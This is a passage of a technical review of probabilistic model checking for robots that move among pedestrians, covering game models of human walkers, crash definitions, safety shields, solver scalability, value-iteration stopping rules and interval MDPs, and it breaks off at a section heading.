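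The percentages come from the MDP with ties removed, so they show what the robot can achieve if people resolve every tie in one particular way. Its guarantee in the full game could be lower. Junges and colleagues also solved games on grids of this size, but they report the solving times and not the resulting safety probabilities. They also do not state which temperature produced the trade-off or whether the person reacts to the robot.

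Even a 99% chance of success would be modest for a robot in daily use. At 20 crossings a day, it would crash or fail to arrive about once every five days.

### How the person treats the robot

Junges and colleagues consider two assumptions about the person. In one, the person walks as if the robot weren't there, so the robot has to do all the avoiding. In the other, the person treats the robot as an additional obstacle and steers around it using the scores learned for stationary objects.

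The second assumption is a guess, made without suitable data on how people avoid a moving robot. It is also risky because the planner picks the strategy that scores best in the model. If the modelled person tends to step aside, that strategy will rely on this and send the robot into gaps that exist only if the real person makes room.

The turn order treats ties cautiously, but it adds to the model's optimism about how well the person avoids the robot. The robot moves first, so the person's scores already reflect its new cell when the person takes their next step. If the two moved at once, the person could react only to the robot's previous cell.

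The nearest-obstacle rule also causes a problem because a nearby robot replaces the real obstacles in the calculation. Suppose the robot stands at (2,2), directly in front of the person in the running example. The avoidance score for going straight is −0.40 for an obstacle one cell ahead and −0.67 for $f_5$. If $f_5$ would otherwise have counted, treating the robot as an obstacle raises the total score for walking into the robot from 0.66 to 0.77, because of the odd table entries described earlier. A planner could also exploit the rule by parking the robot where it makes the modelled person ignore another obstacle.

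It is safer to assume that pedestrians ignore the robot, but that isn't the worst case. Lo and colleagues mention pedestrians who take an interest in the robot, follow it and block its way. Someone who doesn't see the robot until the last moment might also jump in the wrong direction.

The game can cover both of the original assumptions. In each state, the modeller can include one set of scores for a person who ignores the robot and one for a person who avoids it, and let the second player choose between them, as it does for ties. A strategy that meets its requirement in this larger game works for either kind of person and for somebody who notices the robot halfway across. It doesn't cover behaviour that neither set of scores describes.

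*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) addresses human-cyber-physical systems, in which people and automated machinery share control. Its method combines a learned human model with models of the machine and its surroundings, then uses a game solver to search for a controller whose objective is met whatever the modelled human does. The paper states that this guarantee, too, holds only if the human behaves as modelled. Because the model is a coarse abstraction, engineers then validate the automation and adapt it if necessary.

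### What counts as a crash

In the game, a crash means that the robot and the person occupy the same cell. As long as they are in different cells, the robot counts as safe, even if it passes within a hand's breadth of the person or makes the person stumble or swerve off the path.

The size of the cells determines how generous this is. If they were 0.572 metres wide, as in the virtual-room study, the centres of adjacent cells would be 0.572 metres apart, and those of diagonal neighbours about 0.81 metres. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, count a collision when the robot comes within 0.8 metres of a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. By that standard, driving past somebody in the next column at normal speed would be a collision. Their definition also has a gap, because it doesn't count contact with a slowly moving robot.

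The result can depend heavily on how safety is defined. In the crowd simulations of *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, the best-performing method had a collision rate of 3.0% but a 53.2% rate of violating its safety constraint, which is based on a minimum distance from people.

The modeller can easily widen the definition of unsafe to include every state in which the robot and the person are in adjacent cells, then run the check again without changing the model. The guaranteed probability will fall, perhaps sharply, because a person can walk up to a waiting robot. It would be fairer to count an adjacent position as unsafe only if the robot has just moved into it, which requires one more true-or-false variable in the state.

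### People who interfere with the task

A person working at the same table as a robot arm may well have plans concerning the robot, unlike the pedestrians in the behaviour MDP. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (Muvvala, Wells and colleagues, 2024) models an arm that has to arrange objects while a person may relocate them. The person is a player who can choose any available move, and chance affects the outcomes of actions, such as a grasp that fails 10% of the time.

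This gives the person much more power than the pedestrian has in the game of Junges and colleagues. If the person may make one move after every robot move, they can undo everything the robot does, and the robot can't guarantee that it will ever finish. Earlier planners avoided this by capping the total number of human interventions. Muvvala and colleagues point out that with a cap of 30, a robot that has just seen the thirtieth intervention plans as if there will be no more, even though another is likely.

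They replace the cap with a 5% chance, at every state, that the person stops interfering for good. Interference can then last for any length of time but is certain to end eventually. The chance that it continues through 30 opportunities to stop is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. A robot can therefore complete its task against an uncooperative person with no fixed limit on interference, though the 5% is also an assumption and would ideally come from data.

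Game models of object manipulation also have to divide continuous movement into turns. They treat grasping and placing an object as indivisible actions and give the person priority at all other times, so the person can interrupt the arm while it is moving towards an object. Walking has no such natural pauses, so dividing it into turns is more artificial.

In a physical game of tic-tac-toe where either player's marker could accidentally land in a neighbouring cell, the robot's behaviour depended strongly on its objective. When it maximised its own chance of winning, it placed markers near crowded areas, where there were fewer empty cells for them to slip into. When it minimised the human's chance of winning, it tried to leave the human's best move surrounded by empty cells, so that the human was more likely to miss. A robot on a pavement can likewise satisfy its formal objective in ways its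 designers didn't intend.

### Assuming the worst only near a collision

Planning against the worst case at every step makes a robot slow. Lo and colleagues assume the worst only in the last period before a possible collision. Let $x_t$ be the joint state in period $t$, $a_t$ the robot's action, $b_t$ the other people's actions and $r$ the robot's reward. If the danger of a collision ends in period $T$, the robot chooses its actions to maximise

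$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(x_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]+\min_{b_T}Q(x_T,a_T,b_T).$$

The expectation uses an ordinary prediction of how people walk. The minimum applies only to the final period, when a wrong prediction would cause a crash rather than a delay. In practice, the planner looks about four seconds ahead and discards any action after which a pedestrian could cause a collision by changing velocity within a preset limit.

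The experiment compared three planners in 20 simulated crossings with a robot and three pedestrians. Some pedestrians refused to give way and others were overly cautious, but the planners that used a prediction assumed that everyone would cooperate. None of the planners had a collision, and all three had to slow the robot to the safety speed of 0.3 metres per second in every run. The table shows how often the initial plan included slowing down and how much time the robot lost.

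| When the planner assumes the worst | Slowdown planned from the start | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 100% of runs | 4.95 s |
| Only as an emergency check while driving | 30% of runs | 3.35 s |
| In the last period of the plan | 85% of runs | 3.22 s |

Restricting the worst case to the last period cut the delay by 35%. The delay was only 0.13 seconds shorter than with the emergency check, a difference too small to mean much with 20 runs. The clearer benefit is that the robot had to slow down unexpectedly in 15% of runs instead of 70%, so its movements should be smoother and easier for people to read. The same prediction without any safety check led to collisions in 70% of runs.

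Zero collisions in 20 runs is weak evidence, because the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The stronger argument is that the planner removes every action that could lead to a collision, but this depends on the assumed limits of human movement. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that only tests among real people can validate those limits, and they exclude people who deliberately get in the way.

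In the game of Junges and colleagues, the second player acts at any point in the crossing but only where there is a tie, and an unlikely sidestep counts in proportion to its probability. Lo and colleagues instead ignore probability in the final period and rule out any action that could end in a collision. In the worked decision, such a rule would stop the robot from moving forward even on the person's right, where the game guarantees 0.993. This rule needs no accurate estimate of rare movements, which is a considerable advantage given the doubts about softmax, but the robot may wait because of a very unlikely movement.

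### Blocking unsafe actions while the robot moves

A shield is a filter between a planner and the robot's motors. It intervenes only when the planner chooses an action that is too dangerous, either blocking the action or substituting a safer one. The planner can be anything, including a neural network that nobody can verify, because the safety argument concerns only the shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking to limit risk while an agent is still learning by trial and error. In the worked decision, a shield that limits the chance of a crash in the next step to 1% would block the move to the person's left, where the risk is as high as 16.4%. It would allow the move to the right, where the risk is 0.7%, and any turn on the spot. If the modeller had assumed that $f_6$ counts, the risk on the left would appear to be 0.5%, and the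 shield would allow that move too. A shield therefore needs to treat unresolved human behaviour in the same way as a complete plan does.

Even if a shield limits the risk of each step, the risk of the whole crossing can be high. Thirty steps that each carry a 1% risk together carry a 26% risk of a crash. The shield can instead calculate, for each action, the lowest crash probability that the robot could still achieve over the rest of the crossing. But a planner that goes up to the limit at every step may still exceed it over the whole crossing, because the calculation assumes that the robot will take the safest actions from then on, and the planner never does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers shields with probability guarantees, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers shields whose MDP is learned.

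Most shields sort actions into safe and unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) criticises this because a robot's sensors are noisy, so its state may be uncertain. The paper proposes using the sensor readings to adjust the probability that the robot chooses each action, which makes an action that may be unsafe less likely without forbidding it.

A planner that doesn't account for its shield will keep triggering it, like the planner with the emergency check in the experiment by Lo and colleagues. *SHARP* (2021) includes possible future interventions in the plan, so the robot weighs how disruptive an emergency manoeuvre would be against the chance that unlikely human behaviour will trigger one. In simulated driving with recorded human trajectories, it outperformed a planner that used the same predictions but ignored the shield.

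*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* applies a filter of this kind to a learned pedestrian model. For a robot at position $p_R$ and a person at $p_H$, it defines

$$h=\lVert p_R-p_H\rVert^2-R^2,$$

which is positive as long as the two are more than $R$ apart. In the two-agent test, $R$ is one metre. The filter changes the planner's command as little as possible while preventing $h$ from falling too quickly towards zero. It also adds a safety margin to cover errors in the predicted human movements. Simulated encounters show how large those errors tend to be, and a small neural network learns to adjust the margin to the situation.

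In 500 simulated runs among several pedestrians, the filters performed as follows.

| Filter | Collisions | Goal reached in time |
|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjustable margin reduces the share of completed journeys by 11.6 percentage points and avoids most of the collisions. The fixed margin leads to fewer completed journeys and more collisions than the adjustable one, perhaps because a robot that hesitates in the middle of a crowd stays exposed for longer. The pedestrians in these simulations followed a model trained on data without robots, so the results are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

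This filter's formal guarantee applies to one time step, and the experiments aimed for a safety probability of roughly 99% per step. The two-agent test lasts 80 steps, so if violations were independent, that rate would still allow at least one violation in 55% of runs. Solving the game takes far more computation but gives a probability for the entire crossing.

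## How large a scene can be checked

The amount of computation required depends mainly on the number of objects in the scene. The largest game for which Junges and colleagues found a strategy had an 11-by-11 grid and only seven objects.

### States and commands

The behaviour MDP for a scene with $n$ cells and $m$ features has at most $8n\cdot 2^m$ states, since there are eight headings and $2^m$ possible sets of remaining features. Each extra feature doubles this limit, while a larger grid raises it only in proportion to the number of cells. On a 21 by 21 grid, going from seven features to twelve multiplied the reported number of states by 32, from 200,000 to 6.4 million. Enlarging the grid from 11 by 11 to 21 by 21 with seven features only about doubled the number of states.

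Adding the robot multiplies the total again. On the 11 by 11 grid with seven features, it turns 94,000 states into 74 million.

A model of the virtual room in which Zhang and colleagues recorded their walkers would be far larger. The room has about 195 cells of 0.572 metres, and with 16 headings and 24 objects the model would have up to 52 billion states, even without waypoints or a robot. Storing one eight-byte number per state would take about 420 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of the computer that Junges and colleagues used.

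The text that describes the model grows much more slowly. Under the nearest-feature rule, its length is cubic in the number of features, so doubling the numbers of obstacles, pieces of litter and waypoints makes it at most about eight times as long. In the 21 by 21 example, going from seven to twelve features raised the number of commands only from 42,077 to 95,356. Junges and colleagues note an exception when avoiding the robot is a separate task with its own table, because the person's commands then need a separate version for every cell the robot could occupy.

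The descriptions still run to 100,000 lines, whereas a typical PRISM model has at most about 1,000.

Two of the published sizes appear to be misprints. For the 11 by 11 behaviour MDP with four features of each type, the 2018 paper gives 4.9 million states and 3.3 million actions. The formula above allows at most about 4 million states, so the preprint's figure of 2.9 million is more credible. For the 11 by 11 model with seven features, the preprint lists 240,000 choices and 99,000 transitions. Every choice needs at least one transition, so these two numbers are probably swapped, and the 2018 paper seems to repeat the wrong one.

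The second correction affects how common ties appear to be. With 99,000 choices for 94,000 states, at most about 5% of states contain a tie, whereas the printed figure would imply an average of more than two choices per state. The other behaviour MDPs have roughly 5% to 14% more choices than states. Ties are therefore fairly rare, but they were enough to make the minimum and maximum probabilities differ in the test scene.

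### Explicit and symbolic engines

A model checker can store a model in two ways. An explicit engine lists the states one by one and records the transitions of each. For each state, it has to find which of several thousand commands apply. For the 8 by 8 game with seven features, the explicit engine took almost 20 hours to list 16 million states, or about 230 states per second.

A symbolic engine writes each state as a string of bits and stores all the transitions in one decision diagram. To look up a transition, the engine starts at the top and follows one of two edges at each node, depending on the value of a bit, until it reaches an end node containing a probability. It stores identical parts of the diagram only once, so a model with many repeated parts, such as robot rules that are the same wherever the person is standing, takes little space. The 11 by 11 game with 74 million states fits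 into a diagram of 191,290 nodes.

The state counts below appear in both papers, and the building times come from the preprint.

| Model | Obstacles / litter / waypoints | States | Explicit building time | Symbolic building time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, 21 by 21 | 2/2/3 | 200,000 | 2 hours | 41 seconds |
| Person alone, 21 by 21 | 4/4/4 | 6.4 million | Not finished | 6.5 minutes |
| Game, 8 by 8 | 2/2/3 | 16 million | 20 hours | 10 seconds |
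| Game, 11 by 11 | 2/2/3 | 74 million | 197 hours | 19 seconds |
| Game, 16 by 16 | 2/2/7 | 3.1 billion | Not finished | 4.3 minutes |

PRISM-games had no symbolic engine in 2016, so the symbolic times for games are for the simplified version in which the robot also resolves the ties. It had one by 2018, but checking with it was slow. The 8 by 8 games took 4.5 to 80 minutes, and the 11 by 11 game with seven features took 70 hours. The explicit engine checked the 8 by 8 games in 5 to 35 minutes, not counting the time to build them.

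Only the explicit engine could output a strategy, so anyone who wanted to control a robot had to wait for it to build the model. An engineer can check many properties on the same model, but moving a single obstacle requires building a new one.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) removed much of this difficulty with a new symbolic engine for PRISM-games, described in *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games*. They tested it on four of the human–robot games of Junges and colleagues, with 2.6 to 17 million states. The symbolic engine built the largest model in 4.8 seconds and checked it in under three minutes, while the explicit engine ran out of memory. The explicit engine took 2.8 hours to build the model with 8.7 million states, which the symbolic engine built in 2.7 seconds.

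The new engine also outputs strategies, and in the 8.7-million-state game its strategy took 4.6 megabytes instead of 33.3. It saves time when building the model and analysing the graph before the numerical work starts. The explicit engine was faster at value iteration, taking 7.6 seconds compared with 12.

### Thousands of different probabilities

Decision diagrams work best when a model repeats the same values. A hand-written robot model might use only two probabilities, 0.9 for a successful move and 0.1 for a slip, wherever the robot is. In a learned model of a person walking, the probabilities change with the distances and angles of the nearest objects, and every distinct value needs its own end node. The diagrams of the behaviour MDPs in the preprint have between 13,727 and 40,441 end nodes.

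The 2022 benchmarks allow a rough comparison. A hand-written game about investors in a futures market has 14.6 million states and a diagram of 23,779 nodes. The largest walking game has only slightly more states, 17 million, but its diagram has 118,262 nodes.

Varied probabilities also leave few states that can be merged. A checker can safely merge two states if they count the same for the property and have matching choices with the same probabilities of moving into each group of merged states. Computer scientists call this relation bisimulation. If the person would enter the robot's cell with probability 0.163 in one state and 0.164 in another, the checker cannot merge them, even though the difference is too small to measure in practice. Junges and colleagues found that standard merging barely reduced their models.

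The preprint suggests simplifying the model during learning and merging states whose probabilities are nearly equal. Both approaches introduce an error. If each step's distribution changes by at most 0.001, the probability of an event within 30 steps can change by up to about 0.03. That may be acceptable for estimating the chance of arriving on time, but it is too large for checking a 1% limit on crashes.

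Rounding the probabilities has a similar drawback. Rounding to two decimals would leave a model with at most 101 different values, but rare movements would disappear. In the running example, a person who responds to $f_6$ steps left with a probability of 0.0046 and right with 0.0012. After rounding, that person would always go straight.

Junges and colleagues used more modest remedies. They stopped distinguishing between faraway obstacles with identical scores and gave short names to recurring expressions in the code. Together, these changes cut parsing time by 40%. For the MDPs, building the model symbolically and then checking an explicit version performed best. A purely symbolic check was slow because models with many small probabilities need many rounds of value iteration.

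Making obstacles permanent in the walking model could save more, because the state wouldn't have to record which of them remain. With four obstacles, this would reduce the maximum number of states by a factor of 16.

### When value iteration can stop

For the simplified version of the 11 by 11 game, value iteration took about 500 rounds and four hours to converge. Junges and colleagues report that the first 100 rounds took 40 minutes and gave almost the same strategy. But a similar strategy doesn't guarantee an accurate probability, and safety requirements are about the probability.

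The usual rule is to stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next. A small Markov chain used by Azeem and colleagues shows what can go wrong. From its starting state, the chain reaches the target with probability 0.01, fails for good with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the target is 0.5. After $k$ rounds, value iteration gives

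$$x_k=0.5\,(1-0.98^k).$$

If the checker stops once a round changes the value by less than 0.001, it runs for 115 rounds and returns 0.451. The error is about 50 times the threshold, because many small changes are still to come. The symbolic engine of Kwiatkowska and colleagues uses the relative change instead, which would stop the checker at about 0.477 with the same threshold.

Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates the probability. This makes the robot look worse than it is if the checker is computing the probability of crossing safely, but safer than it is if the checker is computing the probability of a crash. Properties with a deadline avoid this problem. For example, 30 rounds give the exact 30-step probability, apart from rounding errors.

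For properties without a deadline, the checker can use interval iteration, which adds a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. This sequence starts at 1 for every state that can still reach the target, and the checker stops when the two sequences are close enough. In the small chain, interval iteration needs 682 rounds for a precision of one in a million, according to Azeem and colleagues.

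Another method, sound value iteration, needs only one round for this chain. Let $r_k(s)$ be the probability of reaching the target from $s$ within $k$ steps, and $d_k(s)$ the probability that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. For a Markov chain in which $d_k$ is below 1 in every undecided state, the true probability $V(s)$ satisfies

$$r_k(s)+d_k(s)\min_{s'}\frac{r_k(s')}{1-d_k(s')}\;\le\; V(s)\;\le\; r_k(s)+d_k(s)\max_{s'}\frac{r_k(s')}{1-d_k(s')},$$

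where $s'$ ranges over the undecided states. Each fraction is the chance of eventual success if every undecided run simply starts again from $s'$. The small chain has only one undecided state, so after one step both bounds equal $0.01+0.98\times0.01/(1-0.98)=0.5$.

Upper bounds need extra care when a player can keep the run going forever. Suppose the person has left, and the robot can either turn on the spot any number of times or make a single attempt to cross that succeeds with probability 0.9. The upper value starts at 1. Turning leads to another state with an upper value of 1, so the maximum over the two choices stays at 1 in every round, even though the robot never crosses if it keeps turning.

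The checker can fix this by finding the loop and lowering its upper value to that of the best exit, here 0.9. In an MDP, it can merge the loop into one state. In a game, the opponent may control some of the exits, so states in the same loop can have different values, and the checker has to keep recomputing which parts of the loop belong together. Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018) gave the first reliable stopping rule for reachability in games in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023) added rules for total and long-run average rewards in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*. An engineer could use these rules to bound the expected number of steps in a crossing.

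### Current game solvers

Unreliable stopping rules have caused large errors. In *Playing Games with your PET*, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024) tested several solvers on games with known answers. Tempest, a solver built on Storm, was wrong in 6 of 13 cases, and in one it returned 0.0003 instead of 0.481. PRISM-games also gave some wrong answers. Meggendorfer and Weininger develop a competing tool, PET, and their tests included games designed to be difficult, so the error rate on walking models could be much lower.

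*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) compared the solvers on two of the human–robot games. Each tool had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and ten minutes to build and solve each game.

| Solver | Guaranteed to within one in a million | 2.6 million states | 17 million states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-games, explicit | No | 544 s | Not finished |
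| PRISM-games, symbolic | No | 16 s | 111 s |
| Tempest | No | 519 s | Not finished |
| PET | Yes | 519 s | Not finished |
| Research extension of PRISM-games, fastest method | Yes | 486 s | Not finished |

The only solver that finished the larger game doesn't guarantee the precision of its results. The others might have finished with more time and memory, but a robot that meets a new arrangement of obstacles on every street can't wait hours for a result.

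Tempest and explicit PRISM-games took almost the same time on the smaller game, although Tempest was much faster on most other benchmarks. This suggests that both spent most of the time building the model from its long description. Tempest solved the investor game with 14.6 million states in 171 seconds, a third of the time it needed for a walking game less than a fifth as large. A learned model with about ten million states can be much harder to solve than other games of that size. In 2024, Parker described turn-based games that large as easily solvable, but he was speaking of games in general.

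Parker puts the practical limit for games in which both players move at once at about three million states, because the solver has to work through a small optimisation problem in every state in every round. The smallest 8 by 8 game of Junges and colleagues is about that size.

Junges and colleagues used Storm to compute the trade-off between speed and safety. Storm handles MDPs but not games, according to Meggendorfer and Weininger. It can still be used if the modeller breaks ties by rule. Reliable stopping rules for MDPs are about a decade old, and nearly all major model checkers include them.

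The second version of PET can also leave parts of a game unexplored. It simulates runs, favouring states that are likely to matter, and updates the bounds only along those runs. It assumes the worst about everything else. If the probability that a run enters the unexplored part is at most one in a million, that part can change the answer by at most one in a million. Junges and colleagues had proposed restricting the search this way, since a robot doesn't need a carefully chosen action for situations it will almost never meet.

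Partial exploration should work well for a walker with a low temperature, who nearly always follows one of a few routes. At a high temperature, the runs spread over much more of the grid, so the solver can skip less of it. The version of PET in the comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues didn't yet support partial exploration for games, so its times don't show how much the method would help with learned models of walking.

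## Checks that allow for errors in the learned probabilities

The game of Junges and colleagues leaves open which of two tied obstacles counts, but it treats every softmax probability as exact. In the running example, the checker uses exactly 0.164 as the probability that the person steps left if the right-hand obstacle counts, although this number depends on scores and weights estimated from a limited set of recordings. An analyst can extend the check to cover errors in these estimates, either by letting the probabilities vary separately in each state or by varying a shared quantity such as the temperature.

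### How score errors change the probabilities

Suppose each movement's summed score may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Softmax gives movement $i$ the odds

$$\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\ne i}e^{x_j/\tau}}.$$

These odds change most when $x_i$ is off by $\varepsilon$ in one direction and all the other scores are off by $\varepsilon$ in the other. The numerator and denominator then each change by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\tau}$, in opposite directions, so the true odds lie within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ of the computed ones.

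With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and a temperature of 0.075, that factor is 1.70. The probability of 0.164 becomes a range from 0.10 to 0.25, and the guaranteed probability that a robot moving forward on the person's left survives the step falls from 0.836 to 0.75. The same score error has less effect at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, the factor is 1.08, and the corresponding probability of 0.35 becomes a range from 0.33 to 0.37.

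A mistake of 0.05 in one entry of the avoidance table is enough to cause an error of 0.02, because the avoidance weight is 0.414. A mistake of 0.1 in the weight itself, which is plausible given Rothkopf and Ballard's simulations, would change the contribution of the −0.67 entry by 0.067.

Multiplying this factor over a whole crossing of 30 steps gives $1.70^{30}$, or more than eight million, which is no use for estimating the probability of a crash. The checker has to compute the combined effect from a model that contains the ranges.

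### Models with ranges of probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. In the definition used by *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), an overview of such models, a transition is either absent or has a lower bound above zero. This keeps the set of possible transitions fixed, which checkers rely on when they search the graph for states that can't reach the target. A softmax model of a walker meets the lower-bound condition automatically.

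Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, use a more general model, the convex MDP. Each state $s$ and action $a$ has a set $F(s,a)$ of allowed distributions, and any mixture of two allowed distributions must also be allowed. In each transition, a player chooses an action, an opponent picks a distribution from the set, and chance determines the next state. Researchers call any MDP with sets of distributions a "robust MDP".

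For a robot that wants to reach its goal $T$ safely, the Bellman equation gains an inner minimum:

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in Act(s)}\ \min_{f\in F(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}f(s')\,V(s')\qquad\text{for } s\notin T.$$

In the person's states the outer maximum becomes a minimum, as before, so the opponent controls both the ties and the errors.

One step of this can be done by hand. Suppose the robot has just moved to (1,2), the cell to the person's front left, and that the right-hand obstacle counts. If the person steps left, they collide with the robot. Suppose also that the robot's chance of completing the crossing is 0.98 if the person steps straight on and 0.90 if they step right.

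| Person's movement | Softmax probability | Range for score errors up to 0.02 | Robot's chance afterwards | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.164 | 0.103 to 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Straight | 0.830 | 0.741 to 0.893 | 0.98 | 0.741 |
| Right | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The worst-case calculation starts with every movement at its lower bound. The bounds add up to 0.848, which leaves 0.152 to distribute. The movement that is worst for the robot receives as much as its upper bound allows, and any remainder goes to the next worst. The step to the left receives 0.147 and the step to the right receives the remaining 0.005. The robot's guaranteed chance is $0.741\times0.98+0.009\times0.90\approx0.73$, compared with 0.82 for the exact softmax probabilities. If waiting guaranteed 0.80, a planner using the softmax probabilities would go and a robust planner would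 wait.

Separate intervals for each probability allow some combinations that no score errors could produce. Score errors of up to $\varepsilon$ can produce exactly the distributions in which every ratio $p_i/p_j$ is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ of its computed value. Each of these limits is a linear inequality, so the set is convex and a convex MDP can use it directly. In this case, replacing the intervals with this set raises the guaranteed chance only from 0.7342 to 0.7345.

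### Intervals from sample counts

An analyst who doesn't trust the softmax formula can skip the scores and count. If people in a certain situation went left in $k$ of $n$ recorded steps, $k/n$ estimates the probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that for independent observations the true value lies within

$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the estimate with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Halving the width takes four times as much data.

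A model contains many such intervals, and a check relies on all of them containing their true values. Setting $\alpha=0.05/m$ for each of $m$ intervals is enough to give 95% confidence that they all do. The table assumes a coarse model with 50 situations and three movements in each, for a total of 150 intervals.

| Recorded steps per situation | Half-width for one interval | Half-width if all 150 must hold |
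|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

Zhang and colleagues recorded roughly 10,000 steps from 25 people in the combined task of their virtual-room study, or about 200 for each of 50 situations if spread evenly. A half-width of 0.15 is too wide to be useful for a movement with a probability of 0.007. Other formulas do better for rare movements. If nobody steps left in 200 observations, for example, the probability is below 1.5% at 95% confidence, but the lower bound is zero and the analyst has to replace it with a small positive number. The softmax model needs far less data because every recorded step helps to fit the same few rewards and weights, but its accuracy depends on how well its formula describes human movement.

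The 95% means that if the analyst repeated the whole study many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce intervals that all contain the true values, and the computed bound on the crash probability would hold whenever they did. It doesn't mean that the robot has a 95% chance of crossing safely. The argument also needs independent observations, but consecutive steps by one person are hardly independent.

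### Drivers in a simulator

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) applied convex uncertainty sets to a learned model of driver behavior. They recorded volunteers driving four courses in a car simulator, for more than an hour in total. A phone app prompted the volunteers to answer calls and texts while driving, and a Kinect camera tracked their arms.

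A clustering algorithm sorted the recordings into 50 types of road situation, based on the next four seconds of road, and then split each type into three groups by arm posture, giving 150 clusters. Each cluster contains the steering from the next 1.2 seconds, which a simple vehicle model turned into paths at about 60 miles per hour. The transition probabilities were the shares of paths that stayed in the lane, moved to the other lane or left the road.

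They chained these clusters into a road with a straight section, a right turn, a left turn and another straight section. The model has 16 locations, seven of which have an attentive and a distracted version, so it is much smaller than the walking games. They then computed the highest and lowest probability of each of four events: leaving the road, finishing without swerving, finishing without braking, and finishing without leaving the right lane.

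Sadigh and colleagues plot detailed results for one driver, for whom distraction and an obstacle in the lane each raised the probability of leaving the road. Treating the observed shares as exact gave markedly lower probabilities of leaving the road than either kind of uncertainty set, and they consider these lower estimates potentially too optimistic for assessing threats. Intervals gave the most pessimistic results. The checks also showed differences between the three drivers reported. One often ended up in the left lane, and two braked often while the third rarely did.

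In between came likelihood sets, which contain every distribution that explains the observed data well enough. With $h_{s'}$ for the observed share of transitions from $s$ to $s'$, the set is

$$F(s)=\Big\{f:\ \sum_{s'}h_{s'}\log f_{s'}\ge\beta\Big\},$$

and a lower $\beta$ makes it larger. An interval keeps only the lowest and highest value of each probability in such a set. It therefore lets several probabilities take extreme values at once, even when the data make that combination very unlikely.

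The sizes of the sets in the driver study are harder to defend. Sadigh and colleagues use a "confidence level" $c$ that, unlike the usual one, gives larger sets at lower values and means no uncertainty at 100%. Their interval for an observed share $p$ runs from $cp$ to $(2-c)p$. At 95%, a share of 0.20 becomes 0.19 to 0.21, however many paths the cluster contains. An hour holds 3,000 separate windows of 1.2 seconds, or 20 per cluster on average. For 4 paths out of 20, which is also a share of 0.20, the ordinary 95% confidence interval is 0.06 to 0.44.

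The study therefore shows that the answers are sensitive to uncertainty, but not how uncertain they are. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the sets' shape, because the two kinds of set derive their size from $c$ in different ways. Sadigh and colleagues don't compare the computed probabilities with how often their drivers left the road.

### What the extra computation costs

An opponent can choose from infinitely many distributions within the intervals, but a worst case always exists at a corner of the interval set. An earlier method therefore turned each corner into an action of an ordinary MDP. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states, so the MDP can become very large.

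Puggelli and colleagues avoid listing the corners. The reachability problem is a linear program in which each state's value must be at least the average value of its successors under every allowed distribution, which gives infinitely many constraints. They replace each inner optimisation with its dual, an equivalent problem with finitely many constraints, and solve everything as one convex program. The solving time then grows only polynomially with the size of the model. A deadline in the property adds a factor proportional to the number of steps it allows.

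They compared their method with PRISM, which solved the same models without uncertainty, and with PARAM, which computes a formula for the probability as a function of unknown parameters. The test case was a protocol in which several computer processes flip coins until they agree on a value. The time limit was one hour.

| States plus transitions | Robust check | PRISM, exact probabilities | PARAM, formula |
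|---|---|---|---|
| 2,604 | 0.1 s | 0.09 s | 657 s |
| 47,132 | 2.1 s | 196 s | Not finished |
| 97,888 | 8.3 s | 1 s | Not finished |
| 1.3 million | 1,341 s | 2,047 s | Not finished |
| 2.0 million | 2,689 s | Not finished | Not finished |
| 14.2 million | Not finished | 1,860 s | Not finished |

The robust check was thus often about as practical as an ordinary one, but it failed on a model close to the size of the smaller walking games. For a walker with three movements, the older method of converting the model to an ordinary MDP may be good enough. The set of probabilities allowed by three intervals has at most six corners, so an MDP with up to six actions for each set of scores gives the same answer. This MDP has no more states than the original model, and existing tools can solve it.

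The same experiments showed how small errors accumulate. With exact coins, the minimum probability that four processes all settle on a particular value rises towards 0.5 as the protocol makes them flip for longer. If one process has a coin that may be off by 1%, that probability soon starts to fall, because a longer run gives the faulty process more chances to interfere. With a possible error of 15%, it quickly drops to zero. In a protocol that devices use to choose network addresses, modest uncertainty made missing the deadline up to about 15 times as likely. The same effect can occur when a robot spends many steps near people.

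### One unknown temperature

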